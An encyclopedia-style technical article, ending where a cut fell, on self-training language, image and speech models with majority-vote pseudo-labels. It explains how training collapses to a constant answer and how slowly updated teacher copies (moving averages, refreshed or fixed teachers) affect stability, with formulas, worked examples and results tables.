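# Slowly updated copies of a model as the source of its own training labels

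## Training a model on its own majority answers

In self-training, a machine-learning model is trained on labels that it produces itself. This removes the need for known correct answers, but a model trained on its own mistakes can grow steadily more confident in them. One common safeguard is to take the labels from a second copy of the model whose weights change more slowly. Researchers have used such lagging copies to train image classifiers, speech recognisers and language models that learn mathematics by reinforcement learning. The danger of reinforcing mistakes is easiest to see in the language models, which can end up giving the same wrong answer to every question when trained without a lagging copy.

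### Why train without correct answers

Reinforcement learning for a reasoning model normally needs an answer key. The model attempts a problem, a program compares its final answer with the correct one, and the training algorithm makes successful attempts more likely. In *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning*, Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues (2025) describe this supervision as increasingly costly, and impractical for complex new tasks. More money may not solve the problem at the edge of human knowledge, because reliable answers become harder to obtain as models reach or pass expert level (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*). Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that superhuman performance will require training on problems that people may be unable to solve.

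A majority vote can replace the answer key. The model answers the same question many times, and the most frequent final answer becomes the label. Voting was first used to get better answers from models that were already trained. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) reports higher arithmetic accuracy for all four language models tested, with 40 sampled solutions per question. The usual explanation, given in *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), is that different sound lines of reasoning lead to the same correct answer, while faulty ones tend to lead to different answers. The majority answer is therefore right more often than a typical single attempt, so training on it can improve the model.

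*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works through the case of two possible answers, where that advantage requires each attempt to be right with probability above one half. The majority of a very large sample is then almost certain to be right, but if the probability is below one half, more sampling makes the majority more likely to be wrong. At a probability of 0.6, a vote of three independent attempts is right 65% of the time and a vote of 25 about 85%. At 0.4, the figures are 35% and 15%. With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes because it needs only to be the most common, but a popular wrong answer can still beat it.

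### One training step

Shafayat and colleagues based a training method, Self-Rewarded Training (SRT), on this vote. *TTRL* (2025) presents a parallel method that applies the same reward to unlabelled test questions. One step of SRT works as follows.

1. The policy, meaning the model in training, writes n solutions to each question in a small batch. Each sampled solution, with its reasoning, is a rollout.
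2. A program extracts the final answers and finds the most frequent one. This answer is the pseudo-label: a label that a model has produced, used in place of a correct answer.
3. Each rollout earns a pseudo-reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it does not:

 r(yᵢ) = 1 if answer(yᵢ) = y_majority, otherwise 0

4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the policy's weights, and the next batch gets its labels from the updated policy.

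This is online labelling: the labels come from the current policy at every step, with no lag.

The fourth step has to turn rewards into a direction of change. Many of these systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from the 2024 DeepSeekMath paper. GRPO scores each rollout against the other rollouts for the same question. The score is the advantage, which *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes as

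Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean reward of the group and σ its standard deviation, computed by dividing by the group size. A positive advantage makes the tokens of that rollout more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

Suppose the policy generates eight rollouts for one question. Five give the answer 12, two give 15 and one gives 9. The pseudo-label is 12, so the five rollouts that match it get a reward of 1 and the other three get 0. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375), or about 0.484. Each rollout with the answer 12 gets an advantage of (1 − 0.625)/0.484 = +0.77, and each of the other three gets (0 − 0.625)/0.484 = −1.29. These values don't depend on whether 12 is correct. If the true answer is 15, the update makes both correct rollouts less likely.

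When a share f of the rollouts agrees with the majority, the formula reduces to +√((1 − f)/f) for those that agree and −√(f/(1 − f)) for those that do not. For eight rollouts this gives:

| Rollouts in the majority | Advantage if in the majority | Advantage if not |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 8 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 5 of 8 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | (none) |

A weak majority is the least trustworthy kind, yet each of its few members receives a large positive advantage. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) identifies this as a way in which GRPO amplifies wrong labels. When a nearly unanimous majority is wrong, a lone correct dissenter receives the heaviest penalty in the table. This is because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on questions where almost all rollouts score alike, a bias that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also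 notes. Once all eight rollouts agree, the rewards are identical and the vote provides no further signal, whether the answer is right or wrong.

SRT's experiments used RLOO instead of GRPO. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts and does not divide by the standard deviation. In the first example, it gives +0.43 to the majority and −0.71 to the rest. GRPO's rescaling can worsen the problem, but the problem occurred in SRT's experiments without that rescaling.

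### How the training collapses

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, on DAPO, a set of 17,398 problems drawn mainly from a competition-training website. Each training step used 16 questions, with 32 rollouts per question. They measured accuracy on three held-out sets of competition problems (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC). For comparison, they also ran the same training with true answers.

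At first the two runs improved at a similar rate. SRT peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at roughly double the base model's accuracy and about 75% of the final accuracy of the run trained with true answers. Its test accuracy then fell sharply, while the run trained with true answers kept improving. As SRT's accuracy fell, its pseudo-reward jumped, and so did its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model, a measure of how far the policy's token probabilities have moved from the base model's. The reward included a small penalty on this divergence, with a coefficient of 0.001, but the penalty did not prevent the jump.

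After 1,200 steps, the model answered every prompt with a boxed 1 surrounded by incoherent text. For example, when asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5 (the correct answer is 8), it wrote "espionage" and then 1.

This is collapse: the pseudo-reward rises or stays high while true accuracy falls, often to near zero. (In representation learning, where a network learns to describe images without labels, the word means that all inputs get the same output.)

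Shafayat and colleagues attribute the collapse to SRT's objective, which rewards agreement among rollouts whether or not they are correct. A policy that gives the same answer to every question always agrees with itself, so every rollout earns the maximum reward and collapse is an optimal solution. A policy that solved every problem correctly would earn the same reward. The researchers expect training to drift to the constant answer when that is easier to learn than mathematics, which would fit their results on different datasets. Training on the easier MATH problems held up for about two epochs (passes through the data) before accuracy fell, and training on the easiest third of DAPO showed no collapse in three epochs.

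*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a feedback loop can lead a model to a wrong consensus. When a wrong answer wins the vote on a question, rollouts that match it receive a reward and correct ones receive nothing. The update therefore makes the wrong answer more common, and it wins the next vote by a wider margin. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* identifies the same fault in self-rewarded training more generally. Wrong majorities are far more common on hard questions, so the loop is more likely to start there.

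Majority-vote training may fail when the model starts out weak. Roy and colleagues applied it to a model with 0.5 billion parameters and found that its early rollouts often contained no correct answer. The model's score on the MATH 500 test fell from 23.4 to 0.0, while the score of a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family rose from 58.2 to about 74.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, reproduced the collapse with a different model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and tracked individual answers. Over the last 50 steps of their majority-vote run, the average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. The maximum reward was 2, including a point for a readable answer format. By the end, nearly every rollout answered 1, which was correct for about 2.4% of the problems, so the remaining accuracy was what the model would score by always guessing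 1.

In one example, the model correctly worked out that two numbers sum to −5/3, then gave 1 as its final answer. The damage seems to be mostly in the last few tokens. Divergence from the starting model rose steeply on the answer tokens and much more slowly on the reasoning. Overall divergence stayed low, unlike in the SRT run, where the reasoning had also become nonsense. Monitoring only average divergence could therefore miss a collapse of this kind.

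Using a larger model did not remove the problem. When Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on its majority-vote answers, its score rose from 76.3% to 79.8% and then fell to 75.1%. This decline was far milder, but it left the model slightly worse than before training. Shafayat and colleagues saw the same base model collapse on DAPO.

Training works in the early phase even though so many of the labels are wrong, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, 2026) offers an explanation. All questions share the same weights, and at practical batch sizes a question's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. Wrong labels that pull in unrelated directions largely cancel across a batch. In five models, Wilson found that the majority-vote update pointed in the same direction as the update from true answers, within error. This result covers individual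 updates, not whole training runs, and training on true answers still finished ahead. It also depends on the errors being unrelated. A policy that answers 1 to everything makes the same error on almost every question, and these errors would add up. Wilson's account is compatible with the collapse if the errors start out unrelated and later become similar, but neither set of experiments follows a single run through that change.

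### Taking the labels from a lagging copy

Some remedies do not change the labels. Shafayat and colleagues could stop a run near its peak by checking accuracy on a small labelled set (1% of DAPO), but stopping rules out any later improvement, and the check requires some true answers. Ye and colleagues blocked the reward from acting directly on the answer tokens, and their runs stayed stable for ten epochs.

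The policy can still write rollouts and earn rewards while a slowly updated copy of the model supplies the labels by majority vote. The copy is called the teacher, and the policy the student. The teacher is usually an older version of the same model, with no greater ability and no access to correct answers, but its labels don't depend on the policy's latest update. If the policy starts answering 1 to everything, a teacher that has not yet changed will still vote for 12 on the question above, and the answer 1 will earn no reward there. With a teacher that never changes, a constant answer is rewarded only on questions where it matches the teacher's majority answer. On the problems that Ye and colleagues used, that would be around 2.4% of questions if the teacher's labels followed the true answers, whereas a policy that supplied its own labels would be rewarded on all of them.

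The possible teachers form one family, which runs from continuous updating to none:

| Source of labels | How its weights change |
|---|---|
| Online labelling | The current policy supplies the labels at every step |
| Moving-average (EMA) teacher | After each update, new teacher = α × old teacher + (1 − α) × policy |
| Periodically refreshed teacher | The copy stays fixed for a set number of steps, then the current policy replaces it |
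| Fixed teacher | The copy dates from the start of training and never changes |

The decay α is the share of the teacher's old weights kept at each update. Setting α to 0 gives online labelling, and setting it to 1 gives a fixed teacher. Refreshing the teacher at every step also gives online labelling, and a refresh interval longer than the run also gives a fixed teacher. The lag is the number of training steps by which the teacher trails the policy. The order of the two middle rows depends on the settings, since a moving average with α very close to 1 can have a longer lag than a copy that is refreshed often.

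Staleness is the loss of label quality that occurs when the teacher has not absorbed the policy's improvements. For example, if the base model gets a two-answer question right 40% of the time, a fixed teacher will probably label it wrongly. If training on other questions raises the policy to 60%, the policy's own majority vote would probably be right, but the fixed teacher would keep supplying the old label. A teacher that is updated faster corrects such labels sooner, but it also picks up the policy's new mistakes sooner. The update rate therefore involves a tradeoff between stability and staleness, and the best setting may differ between tasks.

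It is less clear whether lag prevents collapse or only postpones it. Shafayat and colleagues found that labels stored from the base model made training much more stable, but those labels never change. A teacher that keeps updating will eventually pick up the policy's changes, including any bias towards one answer, and the feedback loop may then resume, more slowly. A few hundred stable steps cannot show that lag prevents collapse, because SRT also improved for its first 400 steps with no lag.

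## What the update rate controls

The number of stable steps needed as evidence depends on how quickly updates replace the teacher's starting weights. Even with a decay of 0.99, the starting weights make up less than 2% of the teacher's average after 400 updates, around where SRT's accuracy peaked. With a decay of 0.9999, they still make up 96%.

### How a moving average forgets

Let P(k) be the policy's weights after training step k, and T(k) the teacher's. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, updated the teacher of an image classifier as follows:

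T(k) = α T(k−1) + (1 − α) P(k)

Each update multiplies everything already in the teacher by α. Two steps therefore give T(2) = α² T(0) + (1 − α) α P(1) + (1 − α) P(2). After K steps the result, which *TRACER* (2026) writes out in general form, is

T(K) = α^K T(0) + (1 − α) [P(K) + α P(K−1) + α² P(K−2) + … + α^(K−1) P(1)]

After K steps, the starting weights make up a share α^K of the copy, and the model's weights from j steps ago make up a share (1 − α) α^j. The second share halves every ln 2 / (−ln α) steps. Manohar, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2021) call this interval the half-life in their paper on *Kaizen*, a speech recognition method.

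A similar argument gives the teacher's lag behind the policy. If the policy's weights move the same distance in the same direction at every step, each step widens the gap between policy and teacher by one step's movement, and the update then multiplies the gap by α. Measured in steps, the gap stops growing when gap = α × (gap + 1), which gives a lag of α / (1 − α) steps.

| α | Half-life (steps) | Lag behind a steadily moving policy (steps) | Starting weights left after 400 steps | Starting weights left after 1,200 steps |
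|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 99 | 1.8% | under 0.001% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 999 | 67% | 30% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 9,999 | 96% | 89% |

The lag takes several half-lives to reach the value in the table. SRT's model answered 1 to everything after 1,200 steps. In a run of that length, a teacher with α = 0.9999 would end about 1,130 steps behind the policy, so it would differ little from a fixed teacher.

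These figures assume an update at every step. Manohar and colleagues updated their teacher every ten steps with a decay of 0.9975, which gives a half-life of 2,769 steps instead of 277. Two systems with the same α can therefore have very different teachers, so comparing them also requires knowing the update interval and the length of the run.

Rounding can slow a teacher further. At α = 0.999, an update moves each teacher weight a thousandth of the way toward the policy's weight. Half-precision numbers, which many systems use to save memory, carry only about three significant digits, so the change is lost to rounding unless the two weights differ by roughly a quarter to a half of their size. Manohar and colleagues had to accumulate the average in full precision. With half precision, some settings did no better than a single round of labels from an unchanging teacher.

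If a teacher is replaced with a copy of the policy every N steps, its age runs from 0 to N − 1 and averages (N − 1)/2 (Guo, Bi and colleagues, 2026, *When Should the Teacher Move?*). Setting this equal to α / (1 − α), the average age with a decay of α, gives N = (1 + α) / (1 − α). A refresh interval of 199 steps therefore matches a decay of 0.99 in average age, and 1,999 steps matches 0.999.

### Smoothing and delay

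A moving-average teacher and a refreshed copy of the same average age can still behave differently, because the moving average smooths the policy's path as well as delaying it. If the policy's weights jitter independently from step to step around fixed values, the jitter in the average is √((1 − α)/(1 + α)) times as large. The ratio is 7% for α = 0.99, 2.2% for 0.999 and 0.7% for 0.9999. The smoothing is weaker in real training, where successive weights are not independent because each step starts from the last. A refreshed copy gets no smoothing, because it takes the policy's weights from a single step, including any jitter.

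Averaging the student's weights can make the teacher more accurate than the student, at least in image classifiers. Tarvainen and Valpola saw this after an initial period of training, and *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* (2024) describes averaged models as more accurate and consistent teachers, with less noise from training on random batches.

The delay becomes a greater drawback as α increases. *Unbiased Teacher for Semi-Supervised Object Detection* (2021) reports tests of α from 0.5 to 0.9999 in a system that also had some true labels. At 0.5, the teacher's accuracy was low and erratic. Accuracy was best at 0.99. At 0.9999, the teacher was steadiest but improved too slowly. Tarvainen and Valpola used 0.99 early in training, when the student was improving fast and its old weights were soon out of date, and 0.999 afterwards. Co-rewarding-II, a method for mathematical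 reasoning, also raises α during training.

In some methods the delay is useful in itself. In *RLP*, Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) reward a model when its reasoning helps it predict the next word better than a teacher that does not reason. They argue that with no lag, the difference between the two would shrink towards zero and encourage degenerate strategies. With a frozen teacher, the model would drift too far from it for a fair comparison. They chose a decay of 0.999.

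Guo and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the teacher's age from the effect of keeping it fixed between updates. They trained Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice chemistry questions, with a teacher that scored the student's answers token by token. The teacher could see a successful answer to the same question when one existed, so the method relied on true answers, not votes. A teacher refreshed every 50 steps has an average age of 24.5 steps, and they matched it with a moving average with decay 0.96, whose average age is 24 steps.

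After 100 steps, the student reached 75.5% accuracy with the refreshed teacher, 71.3% with the moving average and 69.7% with a fixed teacher. Guo and colleagues conclude that freezing the teacher completely between updates matters more than the teacher's age. One evaluation with 210 test questions is weak support for that conclusion, and the order changed in longer runs. By step 300, accuracy with the refreshed teacher had collapsed to zero, as it did with all three random seeds, while accuracy with the moving average was still 71.3%.

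The two teachers seem to have failed in different ways. The refresh at step 150 made the teacher a full copy of the student when the student's token entropy (its uncertainty about each next token) was unusually high, and accuracy fell to zero at step 189. The moving-average run had no sudden collapse, but entropy rose from about 0.7 to 3.0, and final accuracy was well below its peak of 79.8%. The timing is consistent with a temporary disturbance in the first case and a slow drift in the second, but it does not prove either.

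### A feedback loop with two answers

A small calculation shows what each kind of disturbance does when the labels come from votes. The calculation is this reference's own and has not been published. Like *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, it assumes two possible answers and an odd number of votes, so there are no ties.

Let p be the probability that the student gives the wrong answer to a question, and q the probability that the teacher does. The teacher votes seven times. The wrong answer wins if it gets at least four votes, which happens with probability

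V(q) = Σ C(7, k) q^k (1 − q)^(7−k), summed over k = 4, 5, 6, 7

where C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose k votes out of seven. Voting exaggerates whatever lead an answer has: V(0.45) is 0.39, V(0.55) is 0.61 and V(0.7) is 0.87. At each step the student moves a fraction η of the way towards the teacher's vote, and the teacher moves towards the student:

p′ = (1 − η) p + η V(q)

q′ = α q + (1 − α) p

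When α = 0, the teacher is the student from one step earlier, which is close to online labelling. The equations quantify the loop that *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* describes in words.

Training reaches a fixed point when neither p nor q changes. For any α below 1, the second equation then gives q = p, and the first becomes p = V(p). This has three solutions: 0, where the answer is always right; 1, where it is always wrong; and 1/2. None of them depends on α, so online labelling has the same three fixed points.

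The points 0 and 1 attract nearby values, and 1/2 repels them. To see how strongly, take a small distance from 1/2 and ask by what factor λ it grows at each step. The slope of V at 1/2 is s = 140/64, or about 2.19, and λ is the larger root of

λ² − (1 − η + α) λ + (1 − η) α − η s (1 − α) = 0

At λ = 1 the left side equals −η (1 − α)(s − 1), which is negative for every α below 1. The larger root is therefore always above 1, and the distance grows. A higher decay only slows the growth. The table gives the time for the distance to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) when η = 0.1.

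| α | Growth time near 1/2 (steps) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 101 |
| 0.999 | 861 |
| 0.9999 | 8,440 |
| 1 | no growth |

With a slow teacher, the student settles near V(q) within a few dozen steps and then changes only as the teacher does. The teacher's update rate therefore determines the growth time, which is about 1.2 half-lives for the two highest decays below 1. In this model, a run much shorter than one half-life would look stable whether or not it was moving toward the wrong answer.

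Only a fixed teacher stops the error from growing. Its q never changes, so the student settles at V(q). If the teacher starts out wrong 55% of the time, a student with a fixed teacher ends up wrong 61% of the time, but with any moving teacher it eventually reaches 100%. A fixed teacher also limits improvement. If the teacher starts out wrong 45% of the time, the student's error rate stops falling at 39% with a fixed teacher, but eventually reaches 0% with a moving one.

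In *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025) study networks that learn to describe images or video without labels. They show more generally that if training with a constant decay other than 1 converges, the teacher and student become equal and satisfy the same equilibrium conditions as they would without lag. Lag can still change the path training takes and which equilibrium it reaches. In 10,000 simulations of a very simple linear network, training avoided the collapsed solution 92.8% of the time with a moving-average teacher and 82.0% of the time without lag.

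Lag does not always improve those odds. In *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021) analysed a similar linear model and found that a moving average can help early training by setting easier targets, but a very slow one delays learning and can leave more of the network's features trapped near zero. Neither analysis involves votes.

The majority-vote collapse has a resting point of the same kind. Once the policy and the teacher both answer 1 to every question, the teacher's update does not lead out of that state for any value of α. Lag can only affect whether and when training reaches it.

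### Brief fluctuations and steady drift

Lag can change the outcome by keeping a brief disturbance out of the labels. If the student's error probability jumps by d and stays at the new level, the teacher's moves by only (1 − α)d in the first step and by a total of d(1 − α^m) after m steps.

Suppose the student and teacher are both wrong 45% of the time, and one bad update raises the student's error probability to 65%. With α = 0, the next labels come from the disturbed student, so the wrong answer wins most of the votes and the student's error probability climbs towards 100%. With α = 0.999, the teacher's error probability rises only to about 45.1%. The correct answer still wins most of the teacher's votes, and training on these labels brings the student back below 45% within about 15 steps.

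The longer a change in the student lasts, the more it moves the teacher. With α = 0.999, a 20-point rise in the student's error moves the teacher by 0.2 points if it lasts ten steps, but by 10 points if it lasts 693 steps, which is the half-life. Whether a change counts as a fluctuation or as drift depends on how long it lasts compared with the half-life. A higher decay reduces the effect of longer disturbances on the teacher, but it delays lasting improvements by the same amount.

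In real majority-vote training, some of the error seems to change direction from step to step and some seems to persist. Wilson compared the errors that wrong votes added to the update at nine consecutive steps. Their average cosine, which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones, was 0.030, against 0.001 for a random reward. Most of the error changed direction, so a moving average would largely smooth it out. A small part kept the same direction, and the total grew slightly faster than it would have if the errors were unrelated. Nine steps are too few to tell whether the persistent part would eventually dominate.

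Drift may also explain a result in *Real-Time Source-Free Object Detection* (2026), where a detector had to adapt to a new kind of image without true labels. With a decay of 0.999, updating the teacher at every step gave a detection score of 44.0%, while a frozen teacher gave 46.2%. The paper attributes the lower score to the teacher following short-term fluctuations in the student. But at that decay, only a thousandth of a one-step fluctuation reaches the teacher, so errors accumulated over many steps seem a more likely cause. Updating once every half epoch gave 45.8%. Even after 100 updates at this decay, the starting weights still make up 90% of the teacher's average, so that teacher was probably close to frozen too.

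### What the two-answer model leaves out

The model treats each question as if it were trained alone, with η as the effect of that question's own labels. Wilson found that in real training, most of the change in a question's answers comes from the other questions. Because the equations don't connect questions, a shortcut can't spread from one to another, and the model cannot produce the collapse in SRT's experiments. In those experiments, the answer 1 took over questions on which it can rarely have won the vote at first, but in the model, an answer that starts below one half dies out. The growth times also do not predict when an actual run would fail.

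Another of Wilson's experiments shows how much it matters whether errors are linked to features of the answers, such as length. Reversing about 20% of the true rewards at random left the expected direction of the update unchanged. When the same share was reversed by a rule that penalised the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones, the update's cosine with the true direction fell to 0.29. When the rule reversed 31% of the rewards, the update pointed slightly away from the true direction. The two-answer model includes only the rate of wrong labels, so it would give the same result for random and rule-based errors at the same rate.

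The model also understates the harm from old labels, because in it a stale teacher does harm only by voting for the wrong answer more often. After 20 training steps, Wilson relabelled a policy's answers with votes from the frozen starting model. Those votes were right on 33% of questions, almost as often as the policy's own votes (35%), but they delivered 63% of the update that true answers would have given, against 98% for the policy's own votes. This is a substantial loss for a fixed teacher after so little training, although the result comes from a single model and a short run.

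Finally, the equation for q averages answer probabilities, while a moving-average teacher averages weights. Temporal Ensembling, an earlier image-classification method, averaged each example's predictions. Tarvainen and Valpola averaged weights instead so that the teacher could use new information at every step rather than once per epoch. A network's answers do not change in proportion to its weights, so the equation only approximates a moving-average teacher. The approximation is reasonable while policy and teacher are close, but it becomes less reliable as they move apart, which a long lag allows. In the equation, q can never be lower than every value that p has taken, whereas an averaged network can be more accurate than any of the versions averaged.

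## Mean Teacher and speech recognition: lagging teachers with some true labels

The two-answer model also leaves out true labels, which the first systems with lagging teachers had. These systems were semi-supervised, meaning they trained on a small set of labelled examples and a much larger set of unlabelled ones. True labels can stabilise training by themselves, so these systems are weaker evidence about the effect of lag when there are no true labels.

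### Averaging predictions

*Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Laine and Aila, 2016) starts from the Π-model, a method with no lag. The network classifies each image twice, with different random shifts or flips of the image and different random parts of the network switched off. The loss penalises wrong answers on labelled images. It also penalises any difference between the two predictions for an image, labelled or not, on the assumption that small changes to an image don't change its class.

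A single noisy prediction is a poor target. Temporal Ensembling therefore compares the network's prediction with a running average of its predictions for that image in earlier epochs. If z is the latest prediction (a list of class probabilities) and Z is the running total, each epoch ends with

Z ← α Z + (1 − α) z

After t epochs, the target is Z / (1 − α^t), where the division corrects for starting Z at zero. Laine and Aila used α = 0.6, so after two epochs the target is 37.5% the first prediction and 62.5% the second. The network classifies each image once per epoch instead of twice, which made training about twice as fast.

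Because each target changes only once per epoch, the half-life at α = 0.6 is about 1.4 epochs, or 680 steps with 50,000 images in batches of 100. With ten times as many images, it would be 6,800 steps, even if the network learned just as fast. Tarvainen and Valpola removed this dependence on dataset size by averaging the network's weights after every step.

### How Mean Teacher works

Their method, Mean Teacher, keeps both parts of the loss. The classification loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the true class, and it applies only to labelled images. The consistency loss applies to all images:

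J = average of ‖f(x, T, η′) − f(x, P, η)‖²

Here f(x, P, η) is the list of class probabilities that the student, with weights P and noise η, gives for image x. The teacher has weights T and its own noise η′. If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the student gives 0.6 and 0.4, the loss is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Training adjusts P to reduce J, while T changes only through the moving average.

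A network that gives every image the same probabilities has a consistency loss of zero, just as a policy that always answers 1 gets the maximum reward. The classification loss penalizes this solution. With ten equally common classes, the best constant output gives each class 10%, for a classification loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, per labelled image. A network that classifies those images correctly and confidently has a classification loss near zero.

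The consistency loss has little weight at first, because an untrained teacher is mostly wrong. Its weight is multiplied by e^(−5(1 − x)²), where x rises from 0 to 1 over the first 40,000 steps. The multiplier is 0.7% at the start, 29% halfway and 100% at the end. Laine and Aila used a similar ramp-up over 80 epochs. When the weight rose too quickly, their network easily got stuck in a degenerate solution that didn't classify the data meaningfully.

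For the house-number images described below, Tarvainen and Valpola kept the decay at 0.99 until the ramp-up ended and then raised it to 0.999. The lower early decay, which reduces the influence of outdated weights on the teacher faster, helped runs with only 250 labels converge reliably.

### Results with few labels

The main tests used two collections of small images. SVHN has 73,257 training photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 of ten kinds of object, such as cats and cars. The table gives error rates as percentages. Tarvainen and Valpola ran all the methods except Temporal Ensembling, for which they quoted Laine and Aila's results.

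| Dataset and number of labels | True labels only | Π-model | Temporal Ensembling | Mean Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 250 | 27.77 | 9.69 | – | 4.35 |
| SVHN, 500 | 16.88 | 6.83 | 5.12 | 4.18 |
| SVHN, 1,000 | 12.32 | 4.95 | 4.42 | 3.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 46.43 | 27.36 | – | 21.55 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 20.66 | 13.20 | 12.16 | 12.31 |

Mean Teacher's advantage over the Π-model was largest with the fewest labels and disappeared on SVHN when every image was labelled. With 500 labels and 500,000 extra unlabelled images, its error fell to 2.46%, about the same as when it was trained with all 73,257 labels. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, it did no better than Temporal Ensembling. A stronger network made a bigger difference there, reducing the error to 6.28%.

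Tarvainen and Valpola also varied the decay on SVHN with 250 labels, using four runs per setting. Good values spanned roughly an order of magnitude, and performance worsened quickly on either side. At α = 0 the method becomes a variant of the Π-model. The Π-model has no lag, yet it still reduced the error from 27.77% to 9.69%. Lag therefore seems to have improved the targets in this system rather than prevented a collapse.

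### The teacher converges to its student

In *Dual Student*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2019) argued that a moving-average teacher eventually stops giving the student new information, because once the student's weights settle, the teacher's settle at the same values. The teacher then makes the same consistent mistakes as the student and trains the student to repeat them. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) lists this as a main drawback of Mean Teacher.

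Ke and colleagues measured the distance between teacher and student on CIFAR-10, in both weights and predictions. The distance approached zero during training, while two independently trained networks stayed further apart. The researchers also tracked one image that a Mean Teacher student kept misclassifying and that their own method soon classified correctly.

That method trains two students from different starting weights, both with true labels. An image is stable for a student if the student assigns the same class to two noisy versions of it and is confident in at least one of those predictions. If the image is stable for only one student, that student supplies the target for the other. If it is stable for both, the student whose two predictions are closer together supplies the target. If it is stable for neither, neither student supplies a target.

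With 1,000 labels on CIFAR-10, Dual Student's error was 15.74%, compared with 18.78% for Mean Teacher. On SVHN with 250 labels, the errors were 4.24% and 4.35%, a difference well within the variation between runs. The difference was larger when a classifier of handwritten digits had to adapt to a second collection without any labels from it. Dual Student reached 91.5% accuracy, while Mean Teacher reached 80.4% before its accuracy declined with further training.

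The teacher and student do converge, but the distance measurements are weak evidence that this convergence causes errors. The learning rate fell during these runs, so the student's weights changed more slowly and the teacher's would have moved closer to them whether the teacher's targets were good or bad. Dual Student also adds both a second network and a rule for choosing reliable images. Without that rule, two networks trained to agree on every image had an error of 17.38%, so the second network accounts for only about half of the gain on CIFAR-10. Another version of Mean Teacher, which averages weights differently, reached an error of 16.84% without a second student.

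*Adaptive Knowledge Transferring with Switching Dual-Student Framework for Semi-Supervised Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) describes a teacher that is still updated by a moving average, but from a selected student out of two, with a weight that depends partly on that student's loss. This may keep some bad updates out of the teacher, but a mistake that doesn't raise the loss could still get in.

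### Transcripts as labels

In speech recognition, a pseudo-label is a whole transcript. Many systems use connectionist temporal classification (CTC), in which the network outputs a letter, a piece of a word or a blank for each short slice of audio. A program then merges repeated symbols and removes the blanks, so "cc–aa–t" becomes "cat". A network that outputs only blanks produces an empty transcript for every recording. If those transcripts are also its training labels, it matches them perfectly.

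Higuchi, Moritz and colleagues (2021), in *Momentum Pseudo-Labeling for Semi-Supervised Speech Recognition*, first trained a model on 100 hours of transcribed audiobooks. They then used one copy of it as the teacher and another as the student. The teacher transcribed unlabelled audio, and the student learned to produce the same transcripts from a distorted version of the audio. The student also kept training on the transcribed audiobooks.

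When an epoch has thousands of steps, a small change in α greatly changes the share of the starting weights left at the end of the epoch. Higuchi and colleagues therefore set that share to 50% and calculated α from it. This makes the half-life one epoch, whatever the size of the dataset. The resulting values of α ranged from 0.99977 to 0.99989, for half-lives of about 3,000 to 6,000 steps.

The table gives word error rates as percentages. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The audiobook results are for the harder of two test sets.

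| Unlabelled audio | Starting model | Labels never updated | Labels updated every 50 epochs | Moving-average teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 hours of audiobooks | 32.4 | 25.8 | 24.2 | 22.6 |
| 860 hours of audiobooks | 32.4 | 25.0 | 20.7 | 18.1 |
| 450 hours of TED talks | 33.2 | 26.0 | 21.3 | 17.6 |

Stale labels probably explain much of the difference between the last two columns. Labels updated every 50 epochs are about 25 epochs old on average, while the weights in the moving average are about 1.4 epochs old on average. When Manohar and colleagues replaced their teacher every 1,000 or 2,000 steps, the results were much closer to those with a moving average. On UK English videos, the word error rate was 23.4% with replacement and 22.7% with a moving average, and on Italian videos the results were identical.

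Higuchi and colleagues found that training failed in two of the three settings when the teacher did not lag behind the student, even though the training included true labels. They describe the typical collapse as a student that outputs only blanks for unlabelled audio. Results also worsened as the share of the teacher's starting weights remaining after an epoch approached 100%, because the teacher then improved too slowly.

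The runs lasted 200 epochs, or 200 half-lives, so the teacher had long since lost its starting weights. If lag only postponed collapse by a few half-lives, these runs should have had time to fail. However, the starting model already got most words right, and in the two-answer model a teacher that starts out mostly right moves towards the correct answer. Higuchi and colleagues also built each final model from the ten checkpoints with the best validation scores, so a late decline might not appear in their results.

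### How much lag speech recognition needed

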